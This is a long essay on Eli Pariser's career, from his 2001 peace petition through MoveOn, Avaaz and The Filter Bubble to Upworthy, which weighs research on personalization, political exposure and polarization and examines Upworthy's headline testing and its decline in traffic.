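# Eli Pariser: His Work from MoveOn and Avaaz to Upworthy and New_ Public

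## How did a petition after 9/11 lead Eli Pariser to MoveOn and Avaaz?

Eli Pariser (born 1980) is an American organizer, author and founder who has worked since 2001 on how the internet shapes public life. He first became known for an online petition against a military response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. He then ran MoveOn.org, a progressive campaigning group that worked mainly by email. The main dates of his career are these:

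- 2001: launches the petition and joins MoveOn.
- 2004 to 2009: executive director of MoveOn, and afterwards president of its board.
- 2007: Avaaz, an international group on the MoveOn model that he co-founded, goes online.
- 2011: publishes *The Filter Bubble*, a book about how websites select information for each user.
- 2012: co-founds Upworthy, a media company meant to make important subjects popular.
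- 2018: starts a project with the communication scholar Talia Stroud that in 2021 becomes New_ Public, a nonprofit working on online community spaces, which he now co-directs.

Three terms are central to Pariser's later work. *Personalization* is software choosing what each person sees, based on data about that person. Examples from his 2011 appearance on Democracy Now!, *Eli Pariser on the Filter Bubble*, included Yahoo News tracking which articles people read and Netflix storing which films they pick. A *feed* is the ranked stream of posts that a social platform shows a user. *Engagement* means the clicks, shares, comments and time spent that platforms measure and usually try to increase, and it can determine the order of a feed. In a podcast interview with Oldfield (2021), *Eli Pariser on curiosity, the value of democracy*, Pariser pointed to a press report that Facebook gave angry reactions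 more weight than likes in choosing what to show.

Email in 2001 worked differently. A message went to everyone on the list, and no platform ranked it.

### The petition

Pariser finished college at 19 and had joined street protests. He recalled in Mother Jones' *Virtual Peacenik* (2003) that he talked with police at a Washington rally in April 2000 and concluded that scripted confrontation was achieving nothing for the protesters. On September 12, 2001, aged 20, he emailed thirty friends, asking them to tell their representatives in Congress that revenge was not the answer, and supplied a form letter to make this quick.

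The friends passed it on. Pariser put up a website, 9-11peace.org, and later merged it with an online petition calling for "moderation and restraint", according to The Sun's late-2003 interview *Don't Just Sit There*. David Pickering, a college student, probably contributed the petition. According to the biography published by UPI, he and Pariser launched it together, though most profiles don't mention Pickering. Within two weeks, 515,000 people had signed, according to The Nation's 2008 profile *MoveOn.Org Is Not as Radical as Conservatives Think*. Pariser sent the petition to George W. Bush and other world leaders in October, the same month the United States began bombing Afghanistan.

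Pariser still had a list of half a million people, and MoveOn knew how useful such a list was. Joan Blades and Wes Boyd, a married couple who had made their money in software (their best-known product was a screen saver of flying toasters), had started MoveOn in 1998 with a one-sentence petition. It asked Congress to censure President Clinton over the Lewinsky affair and "move on" instead of impeaching him. About half a million people signed, but the House impeached Clinton anyway. After 9/11 MoveOn ran its own petition for restraint, which drew about 30,000 names, far fewer than Pariser's.

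Accounts differ on why MoveOn first contacted Pariser. Boyd told Mother Jones that MoveOn got in touch to offer help. The Sun reports that Peter Schurman, then MoveOn's executive director, called Pariser to ask for his help with a petition. Both may be true. Pariser joined MoveOn in November 2001, the two groups merged their lists, and he became director of international campaigns.

### How the method works

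A petition like this collects an email address from everyone who signs, which is often more useful than the pressure it puts on Congress. The political scientist David Karpf thinks Blades and Boyd's real idea was to treat the signers of a failed petition as members and offer them a next step.

In *The MoveOn Effect*, a conference paper that preceded his book of the same name, Karpf (2009) described how MoveOn changed the meaning of membership. Older civic associations counted people who came to meetings, and the advocacy groups of the 1970s, which recruited by post, counted people who sent a cheque. MoveOn counted anyone who received its emails, including some who didn't know they were members. The definition changed because email is cheaper than post. Postage on 1,000 letters is ten times the postage on 100, so a group that writes by post must drop people who never give. An email to 10,000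 people costs about the same as an email to 100, so MoveOn could keep everyone on its list and wait for an issue that moved them to act.

The follow-up email asked for one small thing, such as a donation towards a particular advertisement, a phone call to a senator, or an evening at a nearby vigil. Staff first tested versions with different subject lines, framings and requests on small samples. They measured how many people opened each version and how many acted, then sent the most successful one to the whole list. Each week they also polled a random sample of members on which issues they were following. MoveOn used the answers and the response rates to decide what to campaign on next. In 2008 it had 3.2 million members, a staff of 23 and no headquarters.

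Pariser described the arrangement to The Nation as a service for busy people, "not unlike Netflix or Flickr". If members didn't click on a campaign, it ended. This made the organization accountable to its members in the way a business is accountable to its customers. Pariser therefore spent years using email opens and clicks to guide decisions before he criticized companies that did the same.

### Iraq and the 2004 election

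The campaign against the invasion of Iraq was the first large test of the method. In December 2002, MoveOn asked members for $40,000 to print an antiwar appeal in the *New York Times*. They gave nearly $400,000, enough to pay for radio and television spots as well. About 9,000 members visited their representatives in Congress. Before a rally in New York in February 2003, Pariser emailed the list to ask what he should say, read nearly 1,000 replies, and quoted one in his speech.

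On February 26, people telephoned, faxed and emailed the Senate and the White House in a "virtual march on Washington" instead of travelling there. MERIP (2003), a research group on the Middle East, put participation at up to one million. The University of Washington's *Internet may mobilize largest antiwar protests ever seen, professor predicts* (2003) reported that the coalition behind the march claimed more than 400,000 registered callers. The lower figure is safer, though it also comes from the organizers.

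The vigils are better evidence that the list could get people to turn out in person. MoveOn suggested candlelight vigils, and by Pariser's account members organized 6,700 of them around the world within four days. Anna Galland, who later joined MoveOn's staff, was then an antiwar organizer in Rhode Island and thought she knew every activist in the state. She told The Nation that she found 500 people on the Capitol steps at a MoveOn vigil in March 2003 and wondered where they had all come from. George Packer, in "Smart-Mobbing the War" (*New York Times Magazine*, March 2003), described MoveOn as the mainstream element of what might be the fastest-growing protest movement in American history.

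The invasion went ahead. "We didn't stop the war," Pariser told The Sun, but he said MoveOn had tripled in size and gained clout it would never otherwise have had. The Nation reports that it grew from 600,000 to 1.6 million members. This became a pattern, with MoveOn losing campaigns but gaining members.

MoveOn next used the list to campaign against President Bush in the 2004 election, which he won. Pariser helped to create the *Bush in 30 Seconds* contest, in which members of the public made half-minute television ads criticizing the president and others voted on some of the prizes. Two entries compared Bush to Nazi Germany, and MoveOn disowned them after complaints. As executive director of MoveOn's political action committee (PAC), the legal vehicle for election spending, Pariser raised over $30 million from more than 350,000 small donors, or roughly $85 each, according to WGBH's *Eli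 Pariser*. MoveOn also had wealthy donors. Capital Research Center's *MoveOn.org* (2009), a conservative critique, pointed out that the financier George Soros and the insurance executive Peter Lewis together gave as much as $5 million in 2003.

### The Petraeus ad, and who decides

On September 10, 2007, MoveOn ran a full-page ad in the *New York Times* about General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, who was about to report to Congress on the troop surge. The ad accused him of "cooking the books for the White House" and punned on his name, calling him "General Betray Us". The Senate soon passed a resolution condemning the ad, sponsored by the Republican John Cornyn. More than 70 senators voted for it, including 22 Democrats by the Capital Research Center's count. The ad harmed MoveOn's cause because it let supporters of the war talk about manners instead of the war. *The Nation*,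 a sympathetic magazine, called it clumsy.

A less public but more serious dispute that year was over funding for the Iraq war. In March 2007 some peace groups wanted Congress to fund only a withdrawal, as an amendment by Representative Barbara Lee proposed. The Democratic leadership preferred a bill that continued to fund the war but attached a timeline. MoveOn asked its members to choose between the leadership's bill and the president's policy, without offering Lee's amendment as an option. The activist Dave Swanson called it "a Stalinist poll". Pariser replied that members were sophisticated enough to see that the leadership's bill was the best available. That answer is weak, because members that sophisticated could have been trusted to consider Lee's amendment too.

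The complaint applies to the whole method. Response rates show which of the staff's proposals members like, but they don't measure support for proposals the staff never made. Justin Ruben, then MoveOn's organizing director, acknowledged in 2008 that members could not vote for the board, fire the staff or frame the questions. HuffPost noted that a board of five later chose Ruben as executive director without consulting the members.

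Pariser stepped down as executive director in 2009, though some biographies say 2008. O'Malley (2009) reported in *MoveOn.org Gets New Executive Director* on February 12, 2009, that Pariser was becoming board president and Ruben was taking his place.

The usual totals for his tenure, 5 million members and $120 million raised, come from biographies such as New America's and the Skoll Foundation's *Eli Pariser*, whose wording is so similar that they must share a source. Both numbers are plausible. Ruben also spoke of five million members in early 2009, and the Capital Research Center, using public election data, put the PAC's receipts at about $99 million over the 2004, 2006 and 2008 elections. But membership had grown by more than a million during 2008, which Karpf attributes largely to viral videos and free Obama merchandise, including stickers that many of the five million had requested.

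### Is it shallow?

Critics call this kind of politics "clicktivism" or "slacktivism". Malcolm Gladwell argued in the *New Yorker* in 2010 that social media do not build the strong personal ties that movements depend on. The writer Evgeny Morozov complained that digital activism offers too many easy ways out, and the political scientist Stuart Shulman warned that mass emails would bury the thoughtful comments sent to federal agencies.

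Marshall Ganz, who organized farm workers before teaching at Harvard, told The Nation that MoveOn did marketing rather than organizing. Its members dealt with the staff and hardly ever with one another, he said, so they developed few leaders and few commitments. Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, had a different objection to MoveOn. He argued that a petition loses its value as it becomes easier to sign, because politicians know how little effort it took. A former Senate aide confirmed this, saying her office added an asterisk when a MoveOn mailing pushed an issue to the top of its weekly mail summary.

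Pariser told The Sun that most people who sign a petition would otherwise have done nothing, not lain down in the street as critics supposed. Once they have signed, he said, they may go on to do more.

Karpf developed this more fully in his 2012 book *The MoveOn Effect*. In *Disruptive Hybridity* (2014), an article adapted from the book, he argues that online petitions replaced the armchair activism of the 1970s, when supporting a cause meant posting a cheque, rather than the activism of the Freedom Riders, who risked their lives against segregation in the 1960s. He grants that a single petition, online or on paper, achieves very little, but for him what matters is the organization that sends it. His example is Wisconsin in 2011, where the governor moved to curb the bargaining rights of public employees' unions. MoveOn gathered 150,000 messages of support for the opposition within days, and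 a coalition of online groups held rallies in every state capital less than two weeks after the bill appeared.

I think the record supports Karpf over Gladwell, but not over Shirky. Wisconsin is evidence that these groups could mobilize people and money quickly, but weaker evidence that they had influence, since the bill passed. MoveOn partly agreed with Ganz, and by 2008 it had set up 250 local councils whose members met in person. It reported 933,800 volunteers for Barack Obama's campaign that year. Although that number is self-reported, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that members only clicked.

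### Avaaz

By then, other groups had begun copying MoveOn. GetUp! did so in Australia, with advice from Ben Brandzel of MoveOn, and Avaaz did so worldwide. Avaaz, whose name means "voice" in several languages, went online in January 2007, though re:publica's *Eli Pariser*, a conference biography, dates the group's founding to 2006. Pariser co-founded it with Ricken Patel, Tom Perriello, David Madden (also a founder of GetUp!), Jeremy Heimans, Andrea Woodhouse and Tom Pravda.

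Avaaz works much like MoveOn. Members suggest campaigns, staff email a promising idea to a test group of 10,000, and if enough of them respond, it goes to all members. Avaaz had a wider reach, employing campaigners in more than 30 countries and choosing issues that crossed borders, such as climate change and human rights. Foundations paid its start-up costs, but since 2009 it has relied on donations from individuals, none above $5,000.

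Besides running petitions, Avaaz sent communications equipment to protesters during the Syrian uprising and smuggled foreign journalists into the country. Thirteen Syrian activists died in a 2012 operation to evacuate the wounded photographer Paul Conroy, and the *New Republic* accused Avaaz of misstating its role in the operation.

Patel ran Avaaz as chief executive until 2021. Pariser chaired its board, but he was still running MoveOn when Avaaz started, so he probably contributed the model and the connections more than any particular campaign. Avaaz counted 68,919,190 members on April 2, 2025, up from about 3 million in 2008. Like MoveOn, it counts anyone who has signed even one petition as a member.

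Both groups depended on owning their email lists, and that advantage was already shrinking. By 2008 younger people were leaving email for social networks. In *On the declining relevance of digital*, an essay written about ten years after his book, Karpf gives the example of *Kony 2012*, a campaign video about a Ugandan warlord. A hundred million people watched it, but YouTube kept the record of who they were, so the charity that made it could contact only those who had also signed up on its own site. By about 2010 Pariser had noticed the same shift from email and separate websites to places like Facebook, where software decided what people saw. He told Oldfield that he did not understand what this meant, so he began calling people to ask.

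## What did The Filter Bubble claim, and how has it held up?

Two surprises led Pariser to look into personalization. On December 4, 2009, a post on Google's blog, "Personalized search for everyone", announced that Google would tailor results even for people who had not logged in. Pariser had assumed that everyone who typed the same words got the same links. He also noticed that his conservative friends had vanished from his Facebook page. He had befriended them after stepping down at MoveOn because he wanted to hear what they thought. He concluded that Facebook had stopped showing their links because he clicked more often on those of his progressive friends. In a 2011 interview with The Marginalian, he started the story with the Google post, but he told Democracy Now! that it began with Facebook.

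He presented his answer in a March 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, and in a book that May, *The Filter Bubble*. He uses the term for the universe of information that personalization builds around each user, who cannot see what was left out.

### The argument

The book describes a cycle with four steps:

1. A site records what a person does. An engineer told Pariser that Google used 57 signals, such as location, browser and past searches.
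2. Software infers the person's interests from this record and from the behavior of similar people.
3. It puts at the top whatever the person is most likely to click.
4. The person picks something near the top, and the software treats the click as fresh evidence of interest.

Pariser called this the "you loop". In one of his examples, you look up an old college girlfriend on Facebook out of mild curiosity. Facebook treats this as a sign of interest and fills your feed with updates about her life. Still mildly curious, you click on the photos of her children, which confirms the guess. Months later you see more of her than of people you care about. In a 2016 interview, Fast Forward Labs' *Eli Pariser on the Ethics of Algorithmic Filtering*, he used Netflix as the example. Someone who starts with two romantic comedies may also love Italian neorealism, but Netflix has no data on that and recommends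 more romantic comedies.

People have always picked newspapers that suit them, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had warned about personalized media in 2000. Pariser argued that the filter bubble was new because each person is alone in it, cannot see it and never chose it. A Fox News viewer knows roughly how Fox leans, but a Google user doesn't know how Google has profiled her. The book's best argument doesn't depend on politics. Newspaper readers who skip a story about a flood in Pakistan still see the headline, so they know there is something they haven't read, but a personalized feed removes the headline too.

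He warned that people would see mostly what they already believed, and that whatever was easy to like would displace important but unpleasant news. It is easy to click "like" on a friend's marathon, he told Democracy Now!, and hard to click it on a story about the tenth year of the war in Afghanistan. Clicks also reflect what people want in the moment more than what they intend to do. Researchers had found that Netflix customers put worthy films like *Schindler's List* in their queues and then watched *Sleepless in Seattle*.

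### Two friends search for "BP"

In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to google "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women living in the northeastern United States. One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information, and her first page mentioned the spill only in an advertisement from BP. Google reported about 180 million results for one friend and 139 million for the other. When he repeated the exercise in 2011 with "Egypt", one friend got results about the protests, while the other's top ten links were about travel.

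These anecdotes each compare two people on one search, with nothing to show what caused the difference. Pariser himself says the friend who saw investment links was not a stockbroker and did not know why she got them. Google's data centers can return different results for the same query, its index changes constantly, and it runs experiments on its users. The different result totals suggest a cause of this kind, since a person's interests have no obvious bearing on how many pages mention BP.

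### What he wanted done

Pariser advised users to vary their habits, comparing them to a mouse that is easy to trap if it always runs the same route. He also suggested deleting cookies, learning a little programming and preferring services with clear rules, such as Twitter, which then showed posts in chronological order. The Twitter example is now dated, because the service, now called X, has since added an algorithmic feed called For You.

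Pariser asked more of companies, which he said should explain what they personalize and on what basis, and appoint independent ombudsmen as newspapers had. Facebook could put an "Important" button beside "Like", or add a slider running from things the user likes to things other people like that the user will probably hate. Amazon could test its guesses by occasionally offering something else to a customer it assumes reads crime books. In the TED talk, he wanted engineers to write civic values into their algorithms, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *A New Form of Filter Failure* (2011). Larry Page, Google's co-founder, told Pariser he didn't think it was a very interesting problem.

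Pariser wanted less from governments than readers might expect. He was skeptical of forcing sites to show both sides, and doubted that a "Do Not Track" list would work because sites could simply shut out anyone who joined it. He preferred to enforce principles that a US government department had recommended in 1973. Under these principles, people should know who holds their data and how it is used, and be able to correct it and stop its reuse for other purposes, while the holders should keep it secure. He also proposed treating personal data as a kind of property and creating an agency to oversee its use. These proposals can be defended on privacy grounds, regardless of how personalization affects people's politics.

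People who argue about filter bubbles often treat three claims as one: that personalization changes what people see, that it narrows the range of political views they see, and that it polarizes them. The evidence for each claim is very different.

### Does personalization change what people see?

Google does personalize search results, though less than the BP story suggests. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues recruited 200 people with Google accounts and had each run 80 searches through a server the researchers controlled. Two newly created accounts sent each query at the same moment as the participant. Any difference between the new accounts' results had to be noise. The researchers measured how often a participant's results differed from a new account's, then subtracted how often the new accounts' results differed from each other. The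 remainder, which they attributed to personalization, averaged 11.7% of results. It was smallest at the top of the page, where people mostly click.

To find the causes, they then built accounts that differed in a single trait, such as age, browser or past searches, and ran 120 queries from each every day for a week. Only location and being logged in made a measurable difference. Search history, clicks and browsing did not, except that one search could affect the results of another made within about ten minutes. For example, someone who looked up Hawaii and then a clothing chain also got a page about whether the chain had a store in Hawaii.

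That counts against the you loop, which depends on a user's history. Hannak and colleagues called 11.7% a lower bound, because Google switched off some personalization for the connection they used, and artificial accounts with a week of activity are a poor substitute for years of searching. Still, much of the variation was harmless, such as directing people to their nearest Home Depot. An extended version, *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), added 100 users of Microsoft's Bing and found a somewhat higher figure for Bing, 15.8%.

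In 2018 DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google by promising not to track people, published a study claiming that Google was still putting users in a filter bubble. Danny Sullivan, who by then worked for Google, called the idea a myth. He replied that Google personalized very little and that differences in results came mainly from location, language and timing, according to Search Engine Land's *DuckDuckGo study says Google search personalization perpetuating ‘filter bubble’*. As a blogger in 2009, Sullivan had called personalized search the biggest change ever to happen in search engines, and Pariser had quoted him in the book's opening.

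Social feeds differ far more from person to person. In March 2021 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, used data from over 2,500 panelists to compare the Facebook feeds of Trump and Biden voters side by side. *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021) reported that Trump voters were seeing a Trump speech and a post by the Fox News host Sean Hannity while Biden voters were seeing articles about vaccine distribution. Pariser pointed out that the tool picked out the largest differences, so it left out posts that everybody likes, such as cute animals. It also could not separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of users' own choices of friends and pages.

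### Does it narrow political exposure?

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) tried to separate those causes in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. All three worked at Facebook, and one also had a post at the University of Michigan. They followed 10.1 million American users who gave their political leaning in their profiles. They labeled 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, by the average leaning of the people who shared each one. An article is "cross-cutting" for a liberal if mostly conservatives share it, and vice versa. They then measured how much cross-cutting news was lost at each stage between what friends posted and what a user clicked.

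| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of hard news if it came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of hard news posted by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction from Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Relative reduction from users' own choice of links | 6% | 17% |

The paper concluded that individual choice limited exposure more than the algorithm did, and most of the subsequent headlines collected by Noema cleared Facebook. The conclusion is right for conservatives, but the paper's own figures show that ranking removed slightly more than choice did for liberals. Who their friends were mattered far more to liberals' exposure than either.

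In a 2015 reply carried by Gizmodo, Pariser called the paper's conclusion an overstatement, arguing that the algorithm narrowed exposure nearly as much as people's own avoidance did. That comparison is fair for liberals but not for conservatives. He also said that only 7% of what people clicked on Facebook was hard news, which he took as support for his other worry, that trivia crowds out public affairs. He seems to have misread the paper, which reports that users clicked on 7% of the hard news in their feeds.

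Pariser gave a better answer in 2016, when he agreed with the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and told Fast Forward Labs that personal choice compounds algorithmic filtering and doesn't excuse it. People choose only from what the ranking has left them, so they end up with a "doubly small range of content". Multiplying the two effects in the table supports his point, though the combined effect is modest. Compared with news from their own side, liberals lose about 14% of news from the other side and conservatives about 21%. These figures come from a six-month snapshot, so they can't show whether the loss grows with each turn of the loop, as the book predicted.

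Meta, Facebook's parent company, later let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that most of what people saw on Facebook came from like-minded friends, pages and groups. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, using data on 208 million users, found that liberal and conservative audiences for political news were more separate in what the feed showed them than in what was available to them, and more separate still in what they engaged with.

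It is less clear how much of this separation the ranking caused. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved thousands of users to a chronological feed. On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, which suggests that the normal ranking narrows exposure. Yet Solomon Messing, one of the researchers on the 2015 study, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that, according to the supplement to Guess's paper, ranking reduced the amount of political content from like-minded sources. He sees no meaningful filter bubble in the 2020 data. A 2024 analysis of YouTube found that someone who followed recommendations at random would probably watch less radical material than users pick for themselves, according to its co-author Manoel Ribeiro in Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024).

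Together, these studies show that people's friends, subscriptions and tastes narrow their political exposure a good deal. The algorithm's own effect is small and isn't always in the direction Pariser predicted.

### Does it polarize people?

This is the claim most people have in mind when they blame filter bubbles, but simply reducing like-minded content has not produced the expected benefit. Nyhan's team cut it by about a third for some of 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 campaign. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of the eight preselected attitudes changed measurably, including affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters). In Guess's study, three months of time-ordered feeds did not significantly change polarization either. However, Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation,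 so the "normal" feed in these comparisons was milder than usual. Three months is also short compared with the years people spend on Facebook.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to create filter bubbles experimentally. They built a copy of YouTube's interface with real videos and gave nearly 9,000 people in four experiments either balanced or slanted recommendations. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the Computational Social Science Lab's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, and then answered questions about their views. The slanted recommendations had little effect. Controlling the recommendations helps separate their influence from the tendency of people with strong views to seek out partisan videos anyway, but a 23-minute session is weak evidence about the effects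 of watching for many years.

Other recent experiments, which altered feeds in a different way, did change attitudes. In a study published in *Science* in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. The extension raised or lowered posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. Seeing fewer such posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The researchers compared this shift to about three years of ordinary change in the United States.

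*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking systems in a large field experiment that combined surveys with records of what participants saw and did. Four were meant to reduce polarization, and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Polarization fell, which was one of three statistically significant effects among the ten main outcomes. The paper's subtitle claims that reducing polarization needn't sacrifice engagement, which matters because a platform has little reason to keep a ranking system that loses users.

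Algorithms can therefore affect how people feel about their political opponents, and Pariser was right that ranking has political effects. But the harm in Piccardi's experiment came from hostile posts, and a feed can be full of those while still showing people many posts from the other side.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues report a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, although their affective polarization did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. If so, studies that switch an algorithm off will miss part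 of its effect. Comparisons like this one also don't isolate the effect of ranking. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that For You, X's algorithmic feed, also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Is the concept a mistake?

Axel Bruns, a media scholar in Australia, argues in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019) that the term caught on without a definition precise enough to test, and that people shifted it from search results to social media as evidence about search came in. Studies of users keep finding that they meet a fair variety of views. He adds that committed partisans often follow the other side closely to attack it. In his view, polarization has social and political causes, and the filter bubble is a technological scapegoat that distracts from them.

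Bruns has the stronger argument about isolation. Pariser wrote of "parallel but separate universes", and readers took him at his word, though his defenders can say that he described something weaker than total isolation, a skewed selection that users cannot see. The charge that software is a scapegoat is harder to sustain after the X experiments, in which changing only the order of posts altered how people felt about their opponents. The software is therefore one cause among several.

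Pariser moved somewhat closer to Bruns's view in a 2021 interview with Julia Angwin for The Markup. Asked about research that had found little sign of filter bubbles, he said the subject was "super complicated" and that he had put too much weight on content and too little on relationships. He thought people who leave to fight for ISIS usually join a community first, find meaning in it and take on its beliefs, and he doubted that many go after watching one video. He still held platforms responsible because their recommendations influence which communities people join.

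He also withdrew an assumption behind the book, that liberals who saw more of Fox News would become more sympathetic to conservatives, and called it naive. He said liberals usually see the most inflammatory clips, which confirm their low opinion of Fox and its viewers, and that having coffee with a Fox viewer works better. Experiments partially support this. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), a mathematical study of how opinions spread, cites an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues in which a bot showed people opposing views for a month. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. In other experiments, exposure to opposing views has reduced hostility, so the backlash is not a general rule.

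The revision was less sudden than it looks. Pariser told Fast Forward Labs in 2016 that, while researching the book, he had found good conversations between left and right on message boards for sports teams and the television series *Lost*. Giants fans could disagree about race or class because they already had something in common.

Angwin asked Pariser whether the filter bubble was worse than he had expected. "It's about as bad as I thought," he replied, and then listed causes that have nothing to do with algorithms, such as Americans living closer to people like themselves and joining more politically uniform organizations. The answer doesn't fit well with his concessions, because the country's division is not evidence for the book if it has mostly other causes. His newer claim, about relationships, is more plausible but harder to test, because an experiment that reranks a feed for a few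 weeks leaves a person's friends and groups largely unchanged.

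## What was Upworthy meant to prove, and what happened to it?

After *The Filter Bubble* came out, Pariser gave many talks about how personalization hides important subjects. He told Fast Forward Labs that he wanted to work on a solution as well as criticize. In March 2012 he and Peter Koechley, a former managing editor of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, launched Upworthy, a website meant to get serious subjects shared as widely as trivial ones. Its mission statement promised material as fun to share as a video "of some idiot surfing off his roof", as Mitchell (2013) reported in *Upworthy gets $8 million, and what's wrong with that?*

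The idea had already worked once at MoveOn. An intern suggested sharing a video of a young man's speech about his two mothers, and MoveOn gave it the headline "Two Lesbians Raised A Baby And This Is What They Got". The video drew a million views, according to Matter's *If a million people saw this story*. If Upworthy could do this regularly, better packaging would be enough to get people to see more about public affairs, without any change to Facebook.

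Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, funded the launch. Upworthy raised $4 million in seed money in 2012 and another $8 million in September 2013, in a round led by Spark Capital, according to VideoNuze. The site carried no advertising at first. It charged nonprofits for sending them potential donors, and the Gates Foundation paid for a section on global health and poverty, according to a 2014 Nieman Lab profile. In 2014 Upworthy began selling native advertising, meaning sponsored posts that resemble a site's own stories. Both the investors and the advertisers gave it reason to want a very large audience.

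### How Upworthy picked a headline

Upworthy's early staff, called curators, searched the web for other people's work that they considered "awesome, meaningful, and visual." They built a new page around each piece and wrote headlines for it. Editors commonly asked for 25 headlines per story (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023, *Negativity drives online news consumption*) and tested the most promising ones.

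*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) explains how Upworthy tested its headlines and describes a public dataset of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. Each headline and its image formed a "package". When someone opened a page on Upworthy's site, the software chose one package at random and displayed it as a link to the new story. It counted how many people received each package and how many clicked. Editors watched the counts on a dashboard, stopped the test when they were satisfied, and usually published the winner. This testing was close to what MoveOn had done with its subject lines. Readers then spread the story, mostly on Facebook, which supplied more than half of Upworthy's referrals in late 2013, according to Poynter.

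One test in the archive compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and some cartoons of children:

| Headline | Click rate |
|---|---|
| "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" | 1.10% |
| "First She Points To The Pretty Child. Then To The Ugly Child…" | 0.85% |
| "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer" | 0.83% |
| "What She Says About These Cartoons Says Something Incredibly Troubling…" | 0.66% |

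The winning headline (the typo is in the original) gives the least information about its story. It is a "curiosity gap" headline, which withholds the subject so that people click to find out. Vaguer headlines didn't always win. In another test, a headline asking readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss had a click rate of 0.92%. A vaguer one for the same story, asking supporters of the troops to give up twelve minutes, had a rate of 0.21%.

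Many of the wins were probably luck. The average package in the archive was shown to about 3,570 people. With that audience, the top two headlines in the table would have received about 39 and 30 clicks, a gap that chance can easily produce. The dashboard showed editors a number labeled "significance", but it was based on comparing each package with earlier tests on the same pages, and engineers kept changing the formula. Stopping a test once the result looks good also produces more false winners. Tests like these are much less reliable for choosing between two good headlines than for rejecting a bad one.

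### From 87 million visitors to 20 million

Upworthy grew very fast. The early figures below come from Mitchell and Nieman Lab. Those from November 2013 onwards come from KPBS's *Upworthy Was One Of The Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), an NPR report which used counts supplied by Upworthy.

| Date | Monthly visitors |
|---|---|
| September 2012 | 8.7 million |
| Around March 2013 | 10 million |
| July 2013 | over 30 million |
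| November 2013 | 87 million |
| December 2013 | 68 million |
| January 2014 | 49 million |
| November 2014 | about 20 million |
| Mid-2017 | about 20 million |

Headline testing may deserve less credit for Upworthy's peak than it usually gets. In a 2024 correction, Matias and colleagues reported that tests between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014 were probably not randomized. A web cache, which stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic, seems to have served everyone the same package for a time and then switched to another. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, including those run while Upworthy's audience nearly tripled.

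As traffic fell, the company looked for a better measure than clicks. In February 2014 it introduced "attention minutes", which counted time only while signs such as a playing video or a moving mouse suggested that someone was still there. In 2015 it hired Amy O'Leary from the *New York Times* to move it from repackaging stories to producing original ones. It let some writers go and dropped the job title "curator", according to *Upworthy pivoted, and you'll never guess what happened next* (Ingram, 2015). In January 2016 it laid off 14 of its 97 employees to pay for more video. Pariser called this "an investment layoff" in Poynter's *Upworthy lays off 14* (2016).

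Much of the new work still depended on Facebook. In 2017 Upworthy said its videos and articles reached about 200 million people a month in Facebook's feed, ten times the number who visited its site.

In January 2017 Upworthy merged with GOOD, a media company that also promoted social causes. About 20 people lost their jobs. Both companies had struggled to find a profitable business model, according to ImpactAlpha's *Good absorbs Upworthy in social-impact media merger*. Digiday's *'Corporate drama almost every day'* describes what followed. Sales went well at first, and Upworthy worked with more than 475 advertisers in the first half of 2018, nearly three times as many as a year earlier. But managers fought over which brands to accept and whether staff should move to Los Angeles. The two sites' combined audience fell from over 13 million in July 2017 to under 6 million in June 2018, according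 to comScore, a measurement firm.

On August 2, 2018, GOOD laid off 31 people, more than 40% of its staff. Most of them worked at Upworthy. Digiday reported that the cuts prompted Pariser to resign, but CNN (2018) reported that he had stepped down the week before. Upworthy survives as a brand for uplifting stories, and Social Media Today (2025) carried an announcement naming GOOD co-founder Max Schorr as its chief executive.

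### Was Facebook to blame?

In December 2013, just as Upworthy's traffic began to fall, Facebook announced in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (Kacholia and Ji, 2013) that its feed would favor "high quality" articles over meme photos. The post didn't mention teasing headlines. Facebook said in an interview that month, quoted by Poynter, that it judged quality mostly by the source, so a low rating for Upworthy could have pushed down everything it published. Facebook did not disclose the site's rating.

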